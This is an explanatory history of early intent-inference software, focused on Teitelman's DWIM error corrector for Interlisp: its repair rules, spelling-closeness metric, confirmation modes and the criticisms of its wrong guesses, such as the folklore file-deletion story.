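# Early attempts to infer what users meant, from Interlisp's DWIM to Microsoft's Office Assistant

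## What does it mean for a program to infer what a user meant?

In intent inference, a computer program estimates what its user is trying to achieve from commands, errors, actions or queries that do not fully specify it. Two of the best-known early examples are DWIM ("Do What I Mean"), an error corrector for programmers that Warren Teitelman wrote at the end of the 1960s, and the Office Assistant, the animated paperclip in Microsoft Office 97. Between the two, researchers built help systems designed to work out a user's plan, and a Microsoft group built Lumière, a prototype that assigned probabilities to what a spreadsheet user might need.

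A programmer is using Interlisp, the version of the programming language Lisp in which DWIM became well known. The programmer has just written a function called FACT, which computes factorials, and wants to display its text on the terminal. The command for this is PRETTYPRINT, but the programmer types PRETTYPRNT and misspells FACT as FACCT.

Without a corrector, Lisp treats only one of the two typos as an error. It rejects PRETTYPRNT because no function has that name. If the programmer then fixes that word but overlooks the other, the line runs, because PRETTYPRINT is a real command and FACCT is a legal name. The computer follows the instruction exactly and reports that FACCT is not printable, so the programmer still has not seen the function. With DWIM switched on, the computer substituted PRETTYPRINT and FACT, printed a short notice of each change, and displayed the definition.

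### Repair, goals and intervention

The guess in that example concerns only which word the programmer was trying to type, and a person could make it while knowing almost nothing about the programmer. Teitelman, in *History of Interlisp* (2008), traces DWIM to this observation. One night he was working at a teletype whose sticking keys doubled characters, which kept causing errors. He realized that any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would have understood his typing, even without knowing what the program did or what he hoped to accomplish with it. He wanted the computer to recognize his "intent" in the same way. This is a thin sense of the word, since it covers what he meant to type but not why he wanted to run it.

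Identifying a goal is harder. Suppose the programmer spells everything correctly and PRETTYPRINT displays FACT. The programmer may be hunting for a bug, about to copy the definition into another file, or only checking that an earlier change went through. A helpful colleague would need to know which, and the command alone doesn't show it. The evidence has to come from what the programmer did before and does next, and from knowledge of what people usually do with such commands. A misspelled function name stops the computation with an error message, which shows when help might be welcome, but a person whose goal goes unrecognized just keeps working.

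The designer must also decide whether the program should act on its guess. When Teitelman began programming in FORTRAN in 1960, he received the message "on line 70, DIMENSION is misspelled". The compiler, the program that translates a programmer's text into machine instructions, had identified the intended word but stopped anyway. Teitelman was appalled and compared this to a parent sending a child to his room for making a mistake. The compiler's designers also had a case, because a compiler that rewrites its input may run a program that nobody wrote. Teitelman answered that people's time costs more than the computer's, but this doesn't establish how often the guesses would be right.

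A program can make the same correction in two situations but ask the user first in only one of them. In the PRETTYPRINT example, DWIM replaced FACCT with FACT without asking. In a sample session in Teitelman's *A Display Oriented Programmer's Assistant* (1977), FACCT appeared inside the body of a function, and DWIM proposed FACT and waited for him to type Y. The consequences of a wrong guess matter as much as the program's confidence in it. A wrong guess in the PRETTYPRINT example would only have shown the user the wrong function, but if the command had been one that deletes a function, a wrong guess about the same misspelling could have destroyed a day's work.

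Most of the systems mix these tasks, and complaints about the systems tend to mix them too. A user who says that a program "misunderstood" may mean that it picked the wrong word or the wrong goal, or that it got both right but should not have interrupted.

### Bayes' rule

The standard way to weigh such guesses is Bayes' rule, which gives the *posterior*, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the evidence. The rule multiplies each hypothesis's *prior*, its probability before the evidence, by its *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

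Suppose the programmer's file also contains a function called FACET. The typed word FACCT is one letter away from both FACT and FACET. To use invented numbers, say the programmer has been working mostly on factorials and means FACT nine times in ten and FACET one time in ten. Someone typing FACT doubles the C once in a hundred attempts, while someone typing FACET hits C instead of E three times in a hundred.

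In a thousand attempts, then, the programmer means FACT 900 times and types FACCT in 9 of them. The programmer means FACET 100 times and types FACCT in 3. FACCT appears 12 times in all, and behind 9 of those stands FACT:

P(FACT | FACCT) = (0.01 × 0.9) / 0.012 = 0.75

The letters alone favored FACET by three to one, but the prior outweighed them. If the programmer instead spends the afternoon dividing attention equally between the two functions, the prior for FACT falls to one half, the expected misspellings become 5 for FACT and 15 for FACET, and the posterior for FACT drops to 25 percent. The best guess changes with the programmer's situation, even though the keystrokes are identical.

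To apply Bayes' rule, somebody has to know or estimate what this person was probably doing and how this person tends to make mistakes. DWIM measured how close the typed word was to each entry on a short list of candidates, without computing any probabilities. But such a list partly serves as a crude prior, because if FACET is not on it, FACET has no chance, however well the letters fit. Two decades later, Lumière applied Bayes' rule explicitly. A posterior of 75 percent is still only a belief, and whether it justifies changing the programmer's text depends on what happens in the other 25 percent of cases.

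### From Cornell's compilers to the paperclip

Others had programmed computers to correct users' mistakes before Teitelman did. At Cornell University, a group around Richard Conway designed a series of languages whose compilers corrected errors: CORC in 1962, CUPL in 1966 and PL/C in the early 1970s. In *CORC*, Conway and Maxwell (1963) described the intended users as "the laymen of the computing world", meaning faculty and students who needed a computer occasionally and preferred to learn as little as possible about it. The CUPL compiler corrected spelling and let student programs run despite minor syntax errors. The PL/C compiler corrected what it could and converted any remaining syntax error into an output statement, so it never failed to compile a program.

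Guessing made good sense where people handed in a deck of punched cards and came back later for the printout. The program could not ask the absent user, so it had to guess or stop. Since the run would otherwise have failed, a wrong guess did little harm, and a right one saved the user a trip.

Teitelman started from the needs of expert programmers sitting at a terminal. In 1965, as a doctoral student at MIT, he set out to write a general game-playing program and soon saw that most of his effort would go into changing it. His thesis, *PILOT* (1966), is about that difficulty. He argued that artificial intelligence programs are too complex for their programmers to predict. A programmer has to run the program, change it and run it again, and the changes get harder as the program grows, until it "freezes", sometimes before it fully works.

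PILOT was a system that sat between the programmer and the program and handled the work of making changes. Its main technique was "advising", which let the programmer attach new code to the entrance or exit of an existing procedure without studying the procedure itself. The new code could change the values going in, skip the procedure, or just keep a record. In one of Teitelman's examples, the user is experimenting with someone else's question-answering program, which can get stuck repeating the same deduction. The user types a request, in something close to English, to quit if a certain function has already been entered more than twice. PILOT translates the request into Lisp and inserts it in the right place.

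PILOT inferred a little of what its user meant. When the user wrote "matches cdr x cdr y" and left out the inner parentheses, PILOT supplied them correctly because it had a record of how many arguments each function takes. But it mostly worked from what its user had told it. Teitelman pointed out that the conventions in his examples were his own and that another user would build different ones. *Toward a Programming Laboratory* (Teitelman, 1969) describes PILOT as handling errors in the same way, taking corrective action based on the user's previous instructions. DWIM relaxed that requirement and could correct a misspelling that the user had given no instructions about.

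Both systems served Teitelman's wider aim of building what he called a programming environment, by which he meant the language and its tools, but also less tangible qualities such as forgiveness of errors and the system's "initiative". Teitelman (1972) argued that programmers with a cooperative and helpful system can give more time and energy to conceiving and designing programs, and can therefore be more ambitious. He valued DWIM partly because he thought that small interruptions, beyond being a nuisance, limited the size of the problem a person would dare to take on.

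Sources disagree about when DWIM was introduced. Teitelman built it at Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, as part of the system then called BBN-Lisp. The *Interlisp Reference Manual* (1974) dates its introduction to 1968, and Xerox's *Interlisp Reference Manual* (1983) repeats that year. However, Teitelman wrote in a 1977 footnote that he began work in 1969 on what became DWIM, and in 2008 he gave 1970 as the year of its introduction. The *Interlisp Timeline*, a chronology on the Interlisp project's website, also gives 1970, but it started from Teitelman's history, so it isn't independent evidence for that date.

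*The BBN-LISP System Reference Manual* (Bobrow, Murphy and Teitelman, 1969), dated April 1969, rules out the latest of these dates. It already describes a "do-what-I-mean feature" that corrects errors without losing the context of the computation, and it has a section on automatic error correction, with headings for parenthesis errors and spelling errors. Work begun that January could just about have reached the manual, but according to the 1977 footnote, the corrector was finished and installed only after months of discussion with a colleague. The first version therefore most likely dates from 1968. The 1970 date may belong to a later version for the PDP-10, the computer that BBN acquired in 1969, though this is a conjecture. BBN-Lisp was renamed Interlisp in 1972, when Teitelman and Daniel Bobrow left for Xerox's research center in Palo Alto.

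In the 1980s some researchers turned from inferring users' words to inferring their goals. They built help systems that compared a user's actions with known plans to infer which one the user was following. In 1993 Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft Research began Lumière, which used probabilities instead of yes-or-no plan matching. Microsoft drew on that research for the Office Assistant in Office 97, switched the Assistant off by default in Office XP in 2001, and left it out of Office 2007.

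Over that period, designers gave their programs increasing amounts of information. The Cornell compilers had the rules of a language and the text of one program. DWIM added a record of names the user had recently worked with, and the later systems added plans and estimates of what people in a given situation tend to need. But the later programs also had a much harder task, so the added information doesn't necessarily show steady progress toward understanding the user. Teitelman's imagined onlooker needed only a knowledge of Lisp and a view of the page. To judge why the user was typing at all, and whether he would welcome an interruption, an onlooker might need to know his project, his habits and what he would be sorry to lose.

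## How did DWIM decide what a programmer meant?

Teitelman designed DWIM around the onlooker he had imagined, who knew Lisp but not the program. *Automatic Error Correction*, the Interlisp manual's section on DWIM, opens with the claim that another Lisp programmer could correct a surprisingly large percentage of users' errors without knowing the program's purpose. DWIM therefore had no representation of what a program was for. It used rules about Lisp, keyboards and common typing slips, and short lists of names the user had recently worked with.

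This version was for the PDP-10, whose 256K of virtual memory made "a more sophisticated DWIM" practical, according to the *Interlisp Reference Manual 1974*. That fits the conjecture that Teitelman's date of 1970 refers to this version and 1968 to a simpler one.

### Enough Lisp to follow the example

The manual's main example is a function with five typing mistakes. A Lisp expression is either an *atom* (a single word or number) or a list in parentheses. To find the value of a list, the interpreter (the part of the system that runs programs) treats the first item as the name of a function and the remaining items as its arguments. So (ITIMES 3 2) multiplies 3 by 2 and gives 6. A word on its own, such as N, usually stands for a variable, and the interpreter looks up its value.

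The factorial of 3 is 3 × 2 × 1, or 6, and the factorial of 0 is 1. A correct definition looks like this:

```
(FACT (LAMBDA (N)
  (COND ((ZEROP N) 1)
        (T (ITIMES N (FACT (SUB1 N)))))))
```

LAMBDA defines a function with one argument, N. Each clause of COND pairs a test with a result, and COND returns the result of the first clause whose test succeeds. Here the first clause returns 1 if N is zero. The second clause's test is T, which means "true", so it covers every other case. It subtracts 1 from N, calls FACT on that number, and multiplies the answer by N.

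The user in the manual typed this instead:

```
(FACT (LAMBDA (N)
  (COND ((ZEROP N9 1)
         ((T (ITIMS N (FACCT 8SUB1 N]
```

The square bracket at the end is legitimate, since Interlisp reads it as all the right parentheses the expression still needs. ITIMS and FACCT are misspellings. On many terminals of the time, the parentheses shared keys with 8 and 9, so the 9 in N9 and the 8 in 8SUB1 are parentheses that the user typed without pressing shift. T has one left parenthesis too many in front of it. Interlisp accepted the definition anyway, because defining a function doesn't run it.

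### From error to repair

Two kinds of error triggered DWIM. An *unbound atom* is a name with no value, and an *undefined function* is a name used as a function but with no definition. On either error, the interpreter called a function named FAULTEVAL, which ordinarily reported the error and then either abandoned the computation or paused it in a "break" so the programmer could examine its state. Switching DWIM on replaced FAULTEVAL with a version that tried to repair the error first. If no repair rule applied, or the user rejected the repair, the ordinary error handling took over.

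A second function, FAULTAPPLY, did the same job when the interpreter received a function and its arguments separately. *The Programmer's Assistant*, another chapter of the manual, explains that a user at the terminal could type LOAD(FOO) instead of (LOAD 'FOO). If a function typed in the first form, with its name outside the parentheses, had no definition, FAULTAPPLY handled the error.

After a successful repair, DWIM evaluated the corrected expression at the point where the error had occurred and returned its value to the interpreter, which continued running the program. DWIM also corrected the expression in the program itself. Lisp makes this fairly easy because it represents programs as lists, so one program can edit another with the same operations it uses on other data. If a program had assembled the faulty expression while running, DWIM could correct a misspelling each time it appeared,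 but there was no stored text to repair.

In the manual's example the user now asks for FACT(3), and DWIM makes its five repairs in the order in which the interpreter runs into the mistakes:

1. The interpreter begins with the test (ZEROP N9 1) and finds that N9 has no value. DWIM reads the 9 as a right parenthesis. This completes (ZEROP N), makes 1 the result of the first clause, and moves everything after it into a second clause, where it belongs.
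2. Since 3 is not zero, the interpreter goes on to the second clause. The extra parenthesis makes T look like the name of a function, and no such function exists. DWIM has a rule for this particular pattern and removes the surplus pair of parentheses.
3. ITIMS has no definition, and DWIM replaces it with ITIMES.
4. To multiply, the interpreter needs the value of the expression that starts with FACCT. DWIM replaces FACCT with FACT.
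5. Before it can call FACT, the interpreter needs the argument, and 8SUB1 has no value. DWIM reads the 8 as a left parenthesis, which produces (SUB1 N).

The computer then prints 6. FACT(3) calls FACT again for 2, 1 and 0, but DWIM fixes each mistake only once, because the definition is already correct by the time FACT first calls itself. When the user displays the function afterwards, they see the corrected version.

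None of these repairs depended on the fact that FACT computes factorials. Suppose the user had typed ADD1, which adds 1, instead of SUB1. Both are real functions, so the interpreter would have raised no error and DWIM would not have started. FACT(3) would have called FACT(4), then FACT(5), and never reached zero. The mistake is obvious only to someone who knows what a factorial is.

DWIM could also miss a simple misspelling if it was legal, as FACCT was in the earlier PRETTYPRINT example. Teitelman covered this case by having PRETTYPRINT call the spelling corrector whenever it received a name with no definition to print. The commands for loading files, setting breaks and editing did something similar. DWIM handled problems beyond the two standard errors only where a programmer had anticipated them and added a call to it.

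### Why spelling came last

DWIM had three sets of repair rules, one for unbound atoms, one for undefined functions at the head of a list, and one for undefined functions passed separately from their arguments. It tried the rules in the relevant set in a fixed order and stopped at the first one that worked. Spelling correction, which Teitelman later called the most common scenario, came last in all three sets.

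For an unbound atom, DWIM first looked for a quotation mark at the front, which Lisp programmers use deliberately as shorthand, and expanded it without printing a message. It then checked for the special notation of CLISP, an extension of Lisp. Next, it changed an 8 or a 9 to a parenthesis, and a 7 at the front to a quotation mark. If the word was an editing command typed outside the editor, DWIM opened the editor on whatever the user had last referred to. It then tried any rules the user had added. It looked for a misspelling only after these checks, and if the error had occurred inside a function, it tried that function's own variables before any longer list.

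The order in which DWIM tried corrections affected the results. Suppose a function has a variable named COUNT and the programmer types COUNT9 instead of COUNT). COUNT9 is very close to COUNT, so a corrector that tried spelling first would have deleted the 9 and left the expression without its right parenthesis.

Parentheses were the harder kind of repair. In the manual's example, the user types

```
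(SETQ X (LIST (CONS 8CAR Y) (CDR Z)) Y)
```

Simply replacing the 8 with a parenthesis isn't enough, because three of the four right parentheses after it have closed the wrong thing. The one after the first Y was meant to close CAR, but since CAR never opened, it closed CONS instead. Only (CDR Z) came out as intended. The parenthesis after it closed LIST instead of CONS, and the last one closed SETQ instead of LIST. DWIM's rule was to suppose that the user had not noticed the slip and had gone on typing as if the parenthesis were there. On that supposition it shifted the later parts to where they would have gone:

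```
(SETQ X (LIST (CONS (CAR Y) (CDR Z)) Y))
```

This is a small, plausible inference about the user's attention, though Teitelman made it once for all users when he wrote the rule. He recalled that these errors were particularly nasty to fix by hand, because the programmer had to rearrange the expression's structure as well as remove the digit.

The rules for undefined functions also covered mistakes other than ordinary typing slips. If the name ended in one of the function's variables, DWIM assumed a missing space, so (MEMBERX Y) became (MEMBER X Y). If the function existed on a file the user had not yet loaded, DWIM offered to load it. This offer came a little closer to helping with a task, but it still relied on local evidence that the program had called a function and the system had a record of where to find it.

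It was not always obvious how to resume a program after a repair. A programmer can misplace a parenthesis so that the final T clause of a COND ends up inside the clause before it. By the time the interpreter reaches T and fails, it has already computed and discarded the value that the earlier clause should have returned. DWIM could move the T clause to the right place, but then it had to compute the lost value again. Some expressions do things that should happen only once, such as adding an item to a list, so DWIM kept a list of functions that were safe to repeat. If the expression used only those functions, DWIM went ahead. Otherwise, it asked the user first.

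### Measuring how close two words are

The spelling corrector received a misspelled word, a list of candidates and a minimum score. It compared the word with the candidates and gave each comparison a score out of 100:

closeness = 100 × (1 − disagreements / length of the longer word)

A wrong letter counts as one disagreement, and so does a missing one. Most calls to the corrector set the minimum at 70.

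| Typed | Candidate | Disagreements | Longer word | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONX | CONS | 1 | 4 letters | 75 | close enough |
| CAT | CAR | 1 | 3 letters | 67 | too far |
| PRETTYPRNT | PRETTYPRINT | 1 | 11 letters | 91 | close enough |
| CNOS | CONS | 0 (letters swapped) | 4 letters | 100 | close enough |
| IPULX | IPLUS | 2 (a swap and a wrong letter) | 5 letters | 60 | too far |
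| IPULX, fast-typist setting | IPLUS | 1 (the wrong letter only) | 5 letters | 80 | close enough |

Dividing by the length makes sense because one wrong letter in a short word like CAR could point to many other words, but PRETTYPRINT is still recognizable with one letter wrong. With a minimum of 70, a word needed at least four letters to be matched despite one substitution and at least seven to be matched despite two. DWIM also dropped a candidate as soon as more than two characters in either word remained unexplained, however long the words were.

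DWIM did not penalize some differences. It treated two characters on the same key, such as 1 and !, as the same character, since the user might only have missed the shift key. It also ignored doubled letters, the fault of the sticking teletype that had given Teitelman the idea, so FACCT scores 100 against FACT. The manual's extreme example is CONNSSS, which also scores 100 against CONS. A long enough run of one letter would have made the disagreements look small relative to the length of the word, so DWIM reduced the word's counted length by one for each doubled letter it ignored. Without that adjustment, according to the manual, DWIM would have corrected XXXXXX to PP.

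DWIM did not penalize swapped letters if they were the only mistake, so even a three-letter editing command with two letters reversed could score 100. If the word contained another mistake, the swap counted too, which is why IPULX fails to match IPLUS. Users could change this with a setting for fast typists. The reasoning was that people who type quickly often reverse letters, while slower typists are less likely to combine a reversal with another mistake in one word. This setting was about all DWIM had to account for how an individual user typed, and the user had to turn it on.

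To make a correction, DWIM also needed one candidate to score higher than all the others. CONZ is one letter away from both COND and CONS, which builds a list. Both names were on DWIM's standard list of functions from the start, and both score 75, which made them eligible but tied, so DWIM made no correction. CONX would tie in the same way. A human reader could often break such a tie by looking at what followed, since the clauses of a COND look quite different from the two arguments of a CONS, but DWIM's metric compared only the letters.

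The same limitation affects the earlier choice between FACT and FACET. FACCT scores 100 against FACT, because of the doubled C, and 80 against FACET. If both names were on the list, DWIM would choose FACT every time, whatever the programmer had been working on. With the invented numbers used to explain Bayes' rule, FACT was the better guess when the programmer had been working mostly on factorials, but the wrong one on the afternoon spent equally on the two functions.

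### Words the user had been using

The programmer's recent work did matter, but it entered through the list of candidates. DWIM used different lists in different situations. A mistyped editing command, for instance, went to a list of editing commands. Four lists existed only for spelling correction, and the system maintained them automatically:

| Spelling list | Errors it served | Where its words came from |
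|---|---|---|
| SPELLINGS1 | Undefined functions in input such as EDTIF(FOO) | Functions the user had called in that format |
| SPELLINGS2 | Other undefined functions | Functions the user had called, defined, loaded or edited |
| SPELLINGS3 | Unbound atoms | Variables the user had evaluated, set or edited |
| USERWORDS | Names passed to commands such as PRETTYPRINT | Functions and variables the user had defined, loaded, edited or displayed |

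SPELLINGS1 and SPELLINGS2 initially contained some common system functions, while USERWORDS was empty. Defining FACT added its name to both SPELLINGS2 and USERWORDS, so DWIM could correct FACCT both when the user asked to see the function and when the function tried to call itself. Knowing Lisp would not have been enough to suggest FACT without having seen this user define it.

Each list had a permanent part and a temporary part. New names usually entered at the front of the temporary part, and using a name again moved it back to the front. The temporary part held up to 30 words on each of the three SPELLINGS lists and up to 60 on USERWORDS. When it overflowed, DWIM dropped the oldest word. Functions that the user called directly from the terminal went into the permanent part of SPELLINGS1 or SPELLINGS2, so DWIM did not drop them.

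A word also gained a permanent place on the list when DWIM picked it as the likely spelling of something the user had mistyped. DWIM moved the word to the front of the whole list, on the principle that a word someone has misspelled once is important. This made the next correction of the same word faster, because DWIM searched from the front and stopped as soon as it found a candidate with no disagreements. DWIM moved the word even if the user rejected the correction, so rejected suggestions also stayed on the list permanently.

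The manual illustrates the dependence on past use with a function named CALLS. If the user has typed CALLS(EDITF) and later types CALLLS(EDITV), DWIM corrects the second line. If the user types CALLLS before CALLS is on the list, the correction fails, even though the function exists and the metric does not penalize the extra L.

Teitelman kept the lists short mainly for speed. Comparing two words took roughly a hundredth of a second, so a full search of 60 words took about half a second, and a thousand names would have taken about ten seconds. The manual calls a search of every name in the system intolerably slow. The lists also served as a crude prior on what the programmer meant, but a faster computer would have removed much of the reason for them. *DWIM*, a chapter in a later manual for the Medley version of Interlisp, shows how to make the corrector consider every function in the system.

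The system also kept track of the last function or variable the user had referred to. After defining FACT, a user could type EDITF() with no argument, and Interlisp would open FACT in the editor. The system was filling in what the user had left out rather than correcting a mistake, much as a listener works out what "it" refers to from the previous sentence.

### Asking, waiting and undoing

Users could choose between two modes that controlled when DWIM asked before making a correction. In TRUSTING mode, it made most corrections immediately and printed a message. In CAUTIOUS mode, the initial setting, it asked before changing one of the user's functions.

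In both modes, DWIM corrected misspellings without asking if they were in a line the user had just typed for immediate execution. This is why, in the earlier examples, DWIM replaced FACCT in a PRETTYPRINT command and merely printed a notice, but waited for approval when FACCT was inside a function. A change to the typed line affected only that command, whereas a change to the function would remain in the program.

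Even in TRUSTING mode, DWIM asked before making some corrections inside functions. It asked before changing a digit to a parenthesis, because this altered the structure of the expression, and before splitting a "run-on" word, where the user might have left out a space, as in AFTERCOND for AFTER COND. When the manual's user runs FACT in TRUSTING mode, DWIM asks about N9 and 8SUB1 and fixes the other three mistakes without asking. In CAUTIOUS mode, it asks about all five.

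The user could answer Y or N, or press the space bar to stop the timer and think. If the user did nothing, DWIM waited for a set time and then used a default answer, which was nearly always YES. In the manual's CAUTIOUS session, the user replies to three of the questions, while the corrections of ITIMS and FACCT go through by default. Even parenthesis repairs went ahead without an answer, although DWIM waited three times as long for those.

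For run-on words, however, DWIM treated an unanswered question as NO if the first of the two words had fewer than three letters or was shorter than the second. By the time of the Medley manual, DWIM did not attempt run-on corrections unless the user switched them on.

Teitelman's 2008 recollection differs somewhat from the manual. He said DWIM corrected very close matches without approval and asked about the rest, with a default of Yes or No that depended on how close the match was. According to the manual, the choice depended mostly on the mode and the kind of correction. He may have been remembering another version. He also recalled that a user would often start a computation, go for coffee, and come back to find it finished with several corrections made. With a default of No, the computation would not have finished.

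The argument for letting DWIM proceed without an answer was that the user could reverse its corrections with UNDO. Interlisp recorded each command the user typed and the changes it caused. If a user set FOO to 5 and then to 10, typing UNDO restored the 5. The record included DWIM's corrections, so the user could reverse one and leave everything else in place. For example, if DWIM had changed PRINTT to PRINT inside a function, the command UNDO : PRINTT reversed only that change.

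According to the manual, a wrong correction did no harm. An error had already occurred, so the user would have had to intervene anyway, and now needed only to interrupt the program, undo the change and make the right one. A footnote mentions one exception, which had reportedly not yet happened: a wrong correction could start a computation that destroyed information before the user could stop it. The argument is good if the user sees the message and recognizes the mistake. It is weaker if the user is away from the terminal, or if the wrong correction lets the program finish with a believable answer.

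### CLISP: new notation through the same door

Teitelman soon found a second use for the mechanism. When Lisp could not interpret an expression, it called FAULTEVAL, which could replace the expression with something else. A programmer could therefore write expressions that were not Lisp and leave DWIM to translate them. In 1971 Teitelman used this to build CLISP (Conversational Lisp), which allowed ordinary arithmetic notation and fewer parentheses.

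In standard Lisp, (X + Y) is an error because X is in the function position but isn't defined as a function. With CLISP switched on, DWIM translated the expression to (PLUS X Y) the first time the interpreter reached it. It translated N-1 to (SUB1 N) in the same way. Words such as IF, FOR and WHILE weren't defined as functions either, so DWIM could catch them and translate whole statements into equivalent Lisp.

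CLISP called for less guessing than spelling correction did. A programmer who wrote (X + Y) had followed a published convention, and DWIM only had to apply it. But DWIM translated each expression only when it was first run, so a program could still contain untranslated parts, which was a problem for anyone who wanted to compile it. Teitelman therefore added DWIMIFY, a function that made all the translations and corrections a run would have made, without running the program. In the Medley version, an unanswered spelling question during this process counted as NO instead of YES.

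After CLISP was introduced, an expression that Lisp rejected could be either a mistake or deliberate CLISP notation. The interpreter reported both in the same way, so DWIM distinguished them by checking for CLISP notation before checking for a misspelling.

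## When did DWIM help, and when did it do harm?

Interlisp's developers believed that DWIM nearly always helped. *Automatic Error Correction* reports that, in their experience with "perhaps fifty different users", DWIM seldom failed to correct an error that the user felt it should have corrected, and almost never made a wrong correction. The 1983 manual's chapter on *DWIM* makes the same claim about "a large number of users".

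The developers' assessment of DWIM is only their impression, since they gave no count of errors or corrections, and it is probably too favorable. Regular users would have learned which mistakes DWIM could fix and stopped expecting it to fix the others, and nobody could report a wrong correction they hadn't noticed. The assessment is believable for misspelled names, though. DWIM searched short lists, required a close match and did nothing if two candidates tied, so it was more likely to leave an error alone than to correct it wrongly.

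### The "no harm" argument

The developers also claimed that even a wrong correction did no harm, because the program had already failed and the user could reverse the change with UNDO. That holds only if there really was an error, the user notices the wrong correction in time, and UNDO can restore everything the correction changed. To help users notice, the developers made DWIM print a message for nearly every correction. If the user had typed ahead when DWIM needed to ask a question, it rang the terminal's bell and set the waiting text aside so that it would not mistake the user's next command for an answer.

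In a footnote, they made an exception for corrections that started a destructive computation, and said that no user had yet lost information this way. Years later, the Medley manual's chapter on *DWIM* repeats that statement along with most of the text around it, so the developers may not have revised it.

### Deleting everything

The best-known story about DWIM describes a loss of this kind. According to the *DWIM* entry in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, Teitelman added a DWIM feature to the command interpreter (the program that carried out commands such as copying and deleting files) at Xerox's Palo Alto research center. A programmer there wanted to free disk space by deleting old backup files. The local editor named backups by adding a dollar sign to the original file name, so he typed `delete *$`, in which the asterisk stands for any sequence of characters.

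There were no backup files, so the computer reported that it could not find `*$`, interpreted the command as `delete *`, and started deleting every file on the disk. He stopped it after losing about half a dozen.

This story is folklore. The entry gives no date and does not name the victim, and Teitelman doesn't mention the incident in his 2008 history. The story also fits poorly with how the Interlisp spelling corrector worked. Its formula gives `*$` and `*` a score of 50, because they disagree on one of the longer word's two characters, and the usual minimum was 70. If the story is true, the command interpreter probably used different rules, so the story doesn't directly contradict the developers' statement about destructive incidents, which concerned Interlisp.

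Even if the story is invented, it shows where the "no harm" argument fails. `delete *$` was a valid command, and the programmer already had what he wanted because there were no backup files. The right response was to do nothing, and without DWIM he would not have had to intervene.

Whether a missing file indicates a mistake depends on the command. Teitelman recalled that when Interlisp could not find a file the user tried to load, the corrector searched a list of file names it had previously encountered. This was reasonable, because people don't usually try to load a file unless they think it exists. But someone cleaning up a disk may well type a pattern without knowing whether any files match it.

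How much harm a wrong guess does also depends on the command. DWIM corrected typed lines without asking, which suits commands that have no lasting effects. If the programmer had asked for a list of his backup files, the same wrong guess would have printed a list that was too long. The effects of a deletion last, and this one began as soon as the notice appeared.

A colleague looking over the programmer's shoulder could have understood the command only by knowing how the local editor named its backup files. Teitelman's imagined onlooker needed to know Lisp, as every Lisp programmer does, but the dollar sign was a convention of one laboratory's software. A colleague who didn't know the convention would probably still have asked before deleting everything, because people rarely want to do that.

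### Whose mistakes did DWIM correct?

The Jargon File also contains the complaint that Teitelman wrote DWIM to fix his own typos, so it would often "make hash" of other people's. Some users claimed its name stood for "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine". According to Teitelman, the corrector took advantage of the most common errors of touch typists, such as doubled letters, reversed letters and shift-key mistakes.

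The spelling rules fit Teitelman's account better. Many people make these mistakes, and when a typo was further from the intended word, DWIM would usually have found no match and left it alone. That could disappoint the user, but it wouldn't have damaged the program.

The parenthesis repairs are a likelier source of damage. DWIM was initially set for terminals with parentheses on the 8 and 9 keys, but some had them on 9 and 0. A user at one of those terminals who forgot to press shift for a left parenthesis would type a 9. DWIM would treat this as a right parenthesis and propose rearranging the expression. Users could change the settings if they knew about them. This is only a possible explanation, since the Jargon File entry gives no examples of the errors behind the complaint.

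Xerox's internal bug reports provide firmer evidence of bad guesses. *DWIM tries to interpret type-in as edit commands* (Sannella, 1984) records a complaint from a user called JonL, who had typed a caret (^) at the top level of Interlisp, outside any editor. He asked why the system did not just report that the caret had no value. The results varied between attempts. In one, the system "corrected" the caret to `if`, then to `EDITP`, and opened an editor on information stored under the word "if".

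Larry Masinter, who had worked on Interlisp with Teitelman, traced the problem to the rule that opened the editor when a user typed an editing command outside it. He thought the rule had been dubious even when Interlisp had only one editor, which worked through typed commands, and that it was "just downright wrong" for DEdit, a newer editor. He removed the rule that evening. He wrote that it had become wrong far more often than right, and that DWIM had to change with the rest of the system for its guesses to stay accurate.

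Masinter did not count the wrong guesses either, but he was maintaining the program and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults. His judgment is hard to reconcile with the developers' claim that DWIM almost never made a wrong correction. That claim may have been accurate for misspelled functions but not for every rule Teitelman added. The Medley manual still includes the claim, but its list of repairs no longer includes the editing rule.

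The rule depended on an assumption about how people edited programs. When they changed editors, DWIM had no way to detect that the assumption was out of date. Spelling lists adapted automatically as users introduced new names, but a programmer had to find and revise the rules by hand.

CLISP, the extension that allowed ordinary arithmetic notation, introduced another kind of wrong guess. According to a primer on the Interlisp project's website, if Interlisp does not recognize a hyphenated name such as MY-FUNCTION as a function, DWIM may treat the hyphen as a minus sign, try to subtract FUNCTION from MY, and change the user's program accordingly. In 2008, Teitelman described CLISP as one of the less successful features, "although loved by some".

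### Can a correction hide an error?

A Lisp programmer may also want the error message. Daly (2023), in *DWIM reference in Lisp In Small Pieces*, quotes Christian Queinnec's Lisp textbook, which discusses proposals to let a language accept more kinds of expression. Queinnec mentioned DWIM as a system that could recover from (1 + 2), where the function is in the second position. He called such additions dangerous because they "reduce the number of erroneous forms" and so hide mistakes that would otherwise be easy to find. He also thought they saved little code and were rarely used.

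One of his examples treats numbers as functions, so that 2 applied to a list returns the item at position 2. In ordinary Lisp, a number in the function position is an error, often caused by a misplaced parenthesis. If the language accepts the number, the program continues with whatever item it finds, and the programmer may not discover the mistake until much later.

Spelling correction is less vulnerable to this objection. When DWIM replaced ITIMS with ITIMES, it reported the error and changed the program, so ITIMS did not become an acceptable name for multiplication. But a programmer who overlooked the message lost a useful warning. If the programmer had forgotten to write a function, DWIM might replace its name with the similar name of an existing function, and the program would run without the missing part.

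In the same discussion, Masinter replied that DWIM usually intervened only when there would otherwise have been an error. This doesn't fully answer Queinnec, who wanted the programmer to see the error. Masinter's more helpful point was that DWIM changes the source code, so an expression such as (1 + 2) is usually translated only once and the programmer can inspect the result. Masinter largely agreed with Queinnec about usefulness. He had never used CLISP's arithmetic notation and doubted that any of Medley's own code contained it.

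In 1991, Masinter wrote that DWIM had "fallen into disrepute" and that no programming system of the day would have "the audacity" to guess what a programmer meant. His account is good evidence of DWIM's reputation among programmers, but not of how often its guesses were wrong. In 2008, Teitelman acknowledged that some people "reviled" DWIM but still defended it, arguing that people's time was worth more than the computer's. That defense is strongest where DWIM fixed an obvious typo and the programmer could keep working. It is much weaker for JonL's caret, because he had to spend time finding out why an editor had opened.

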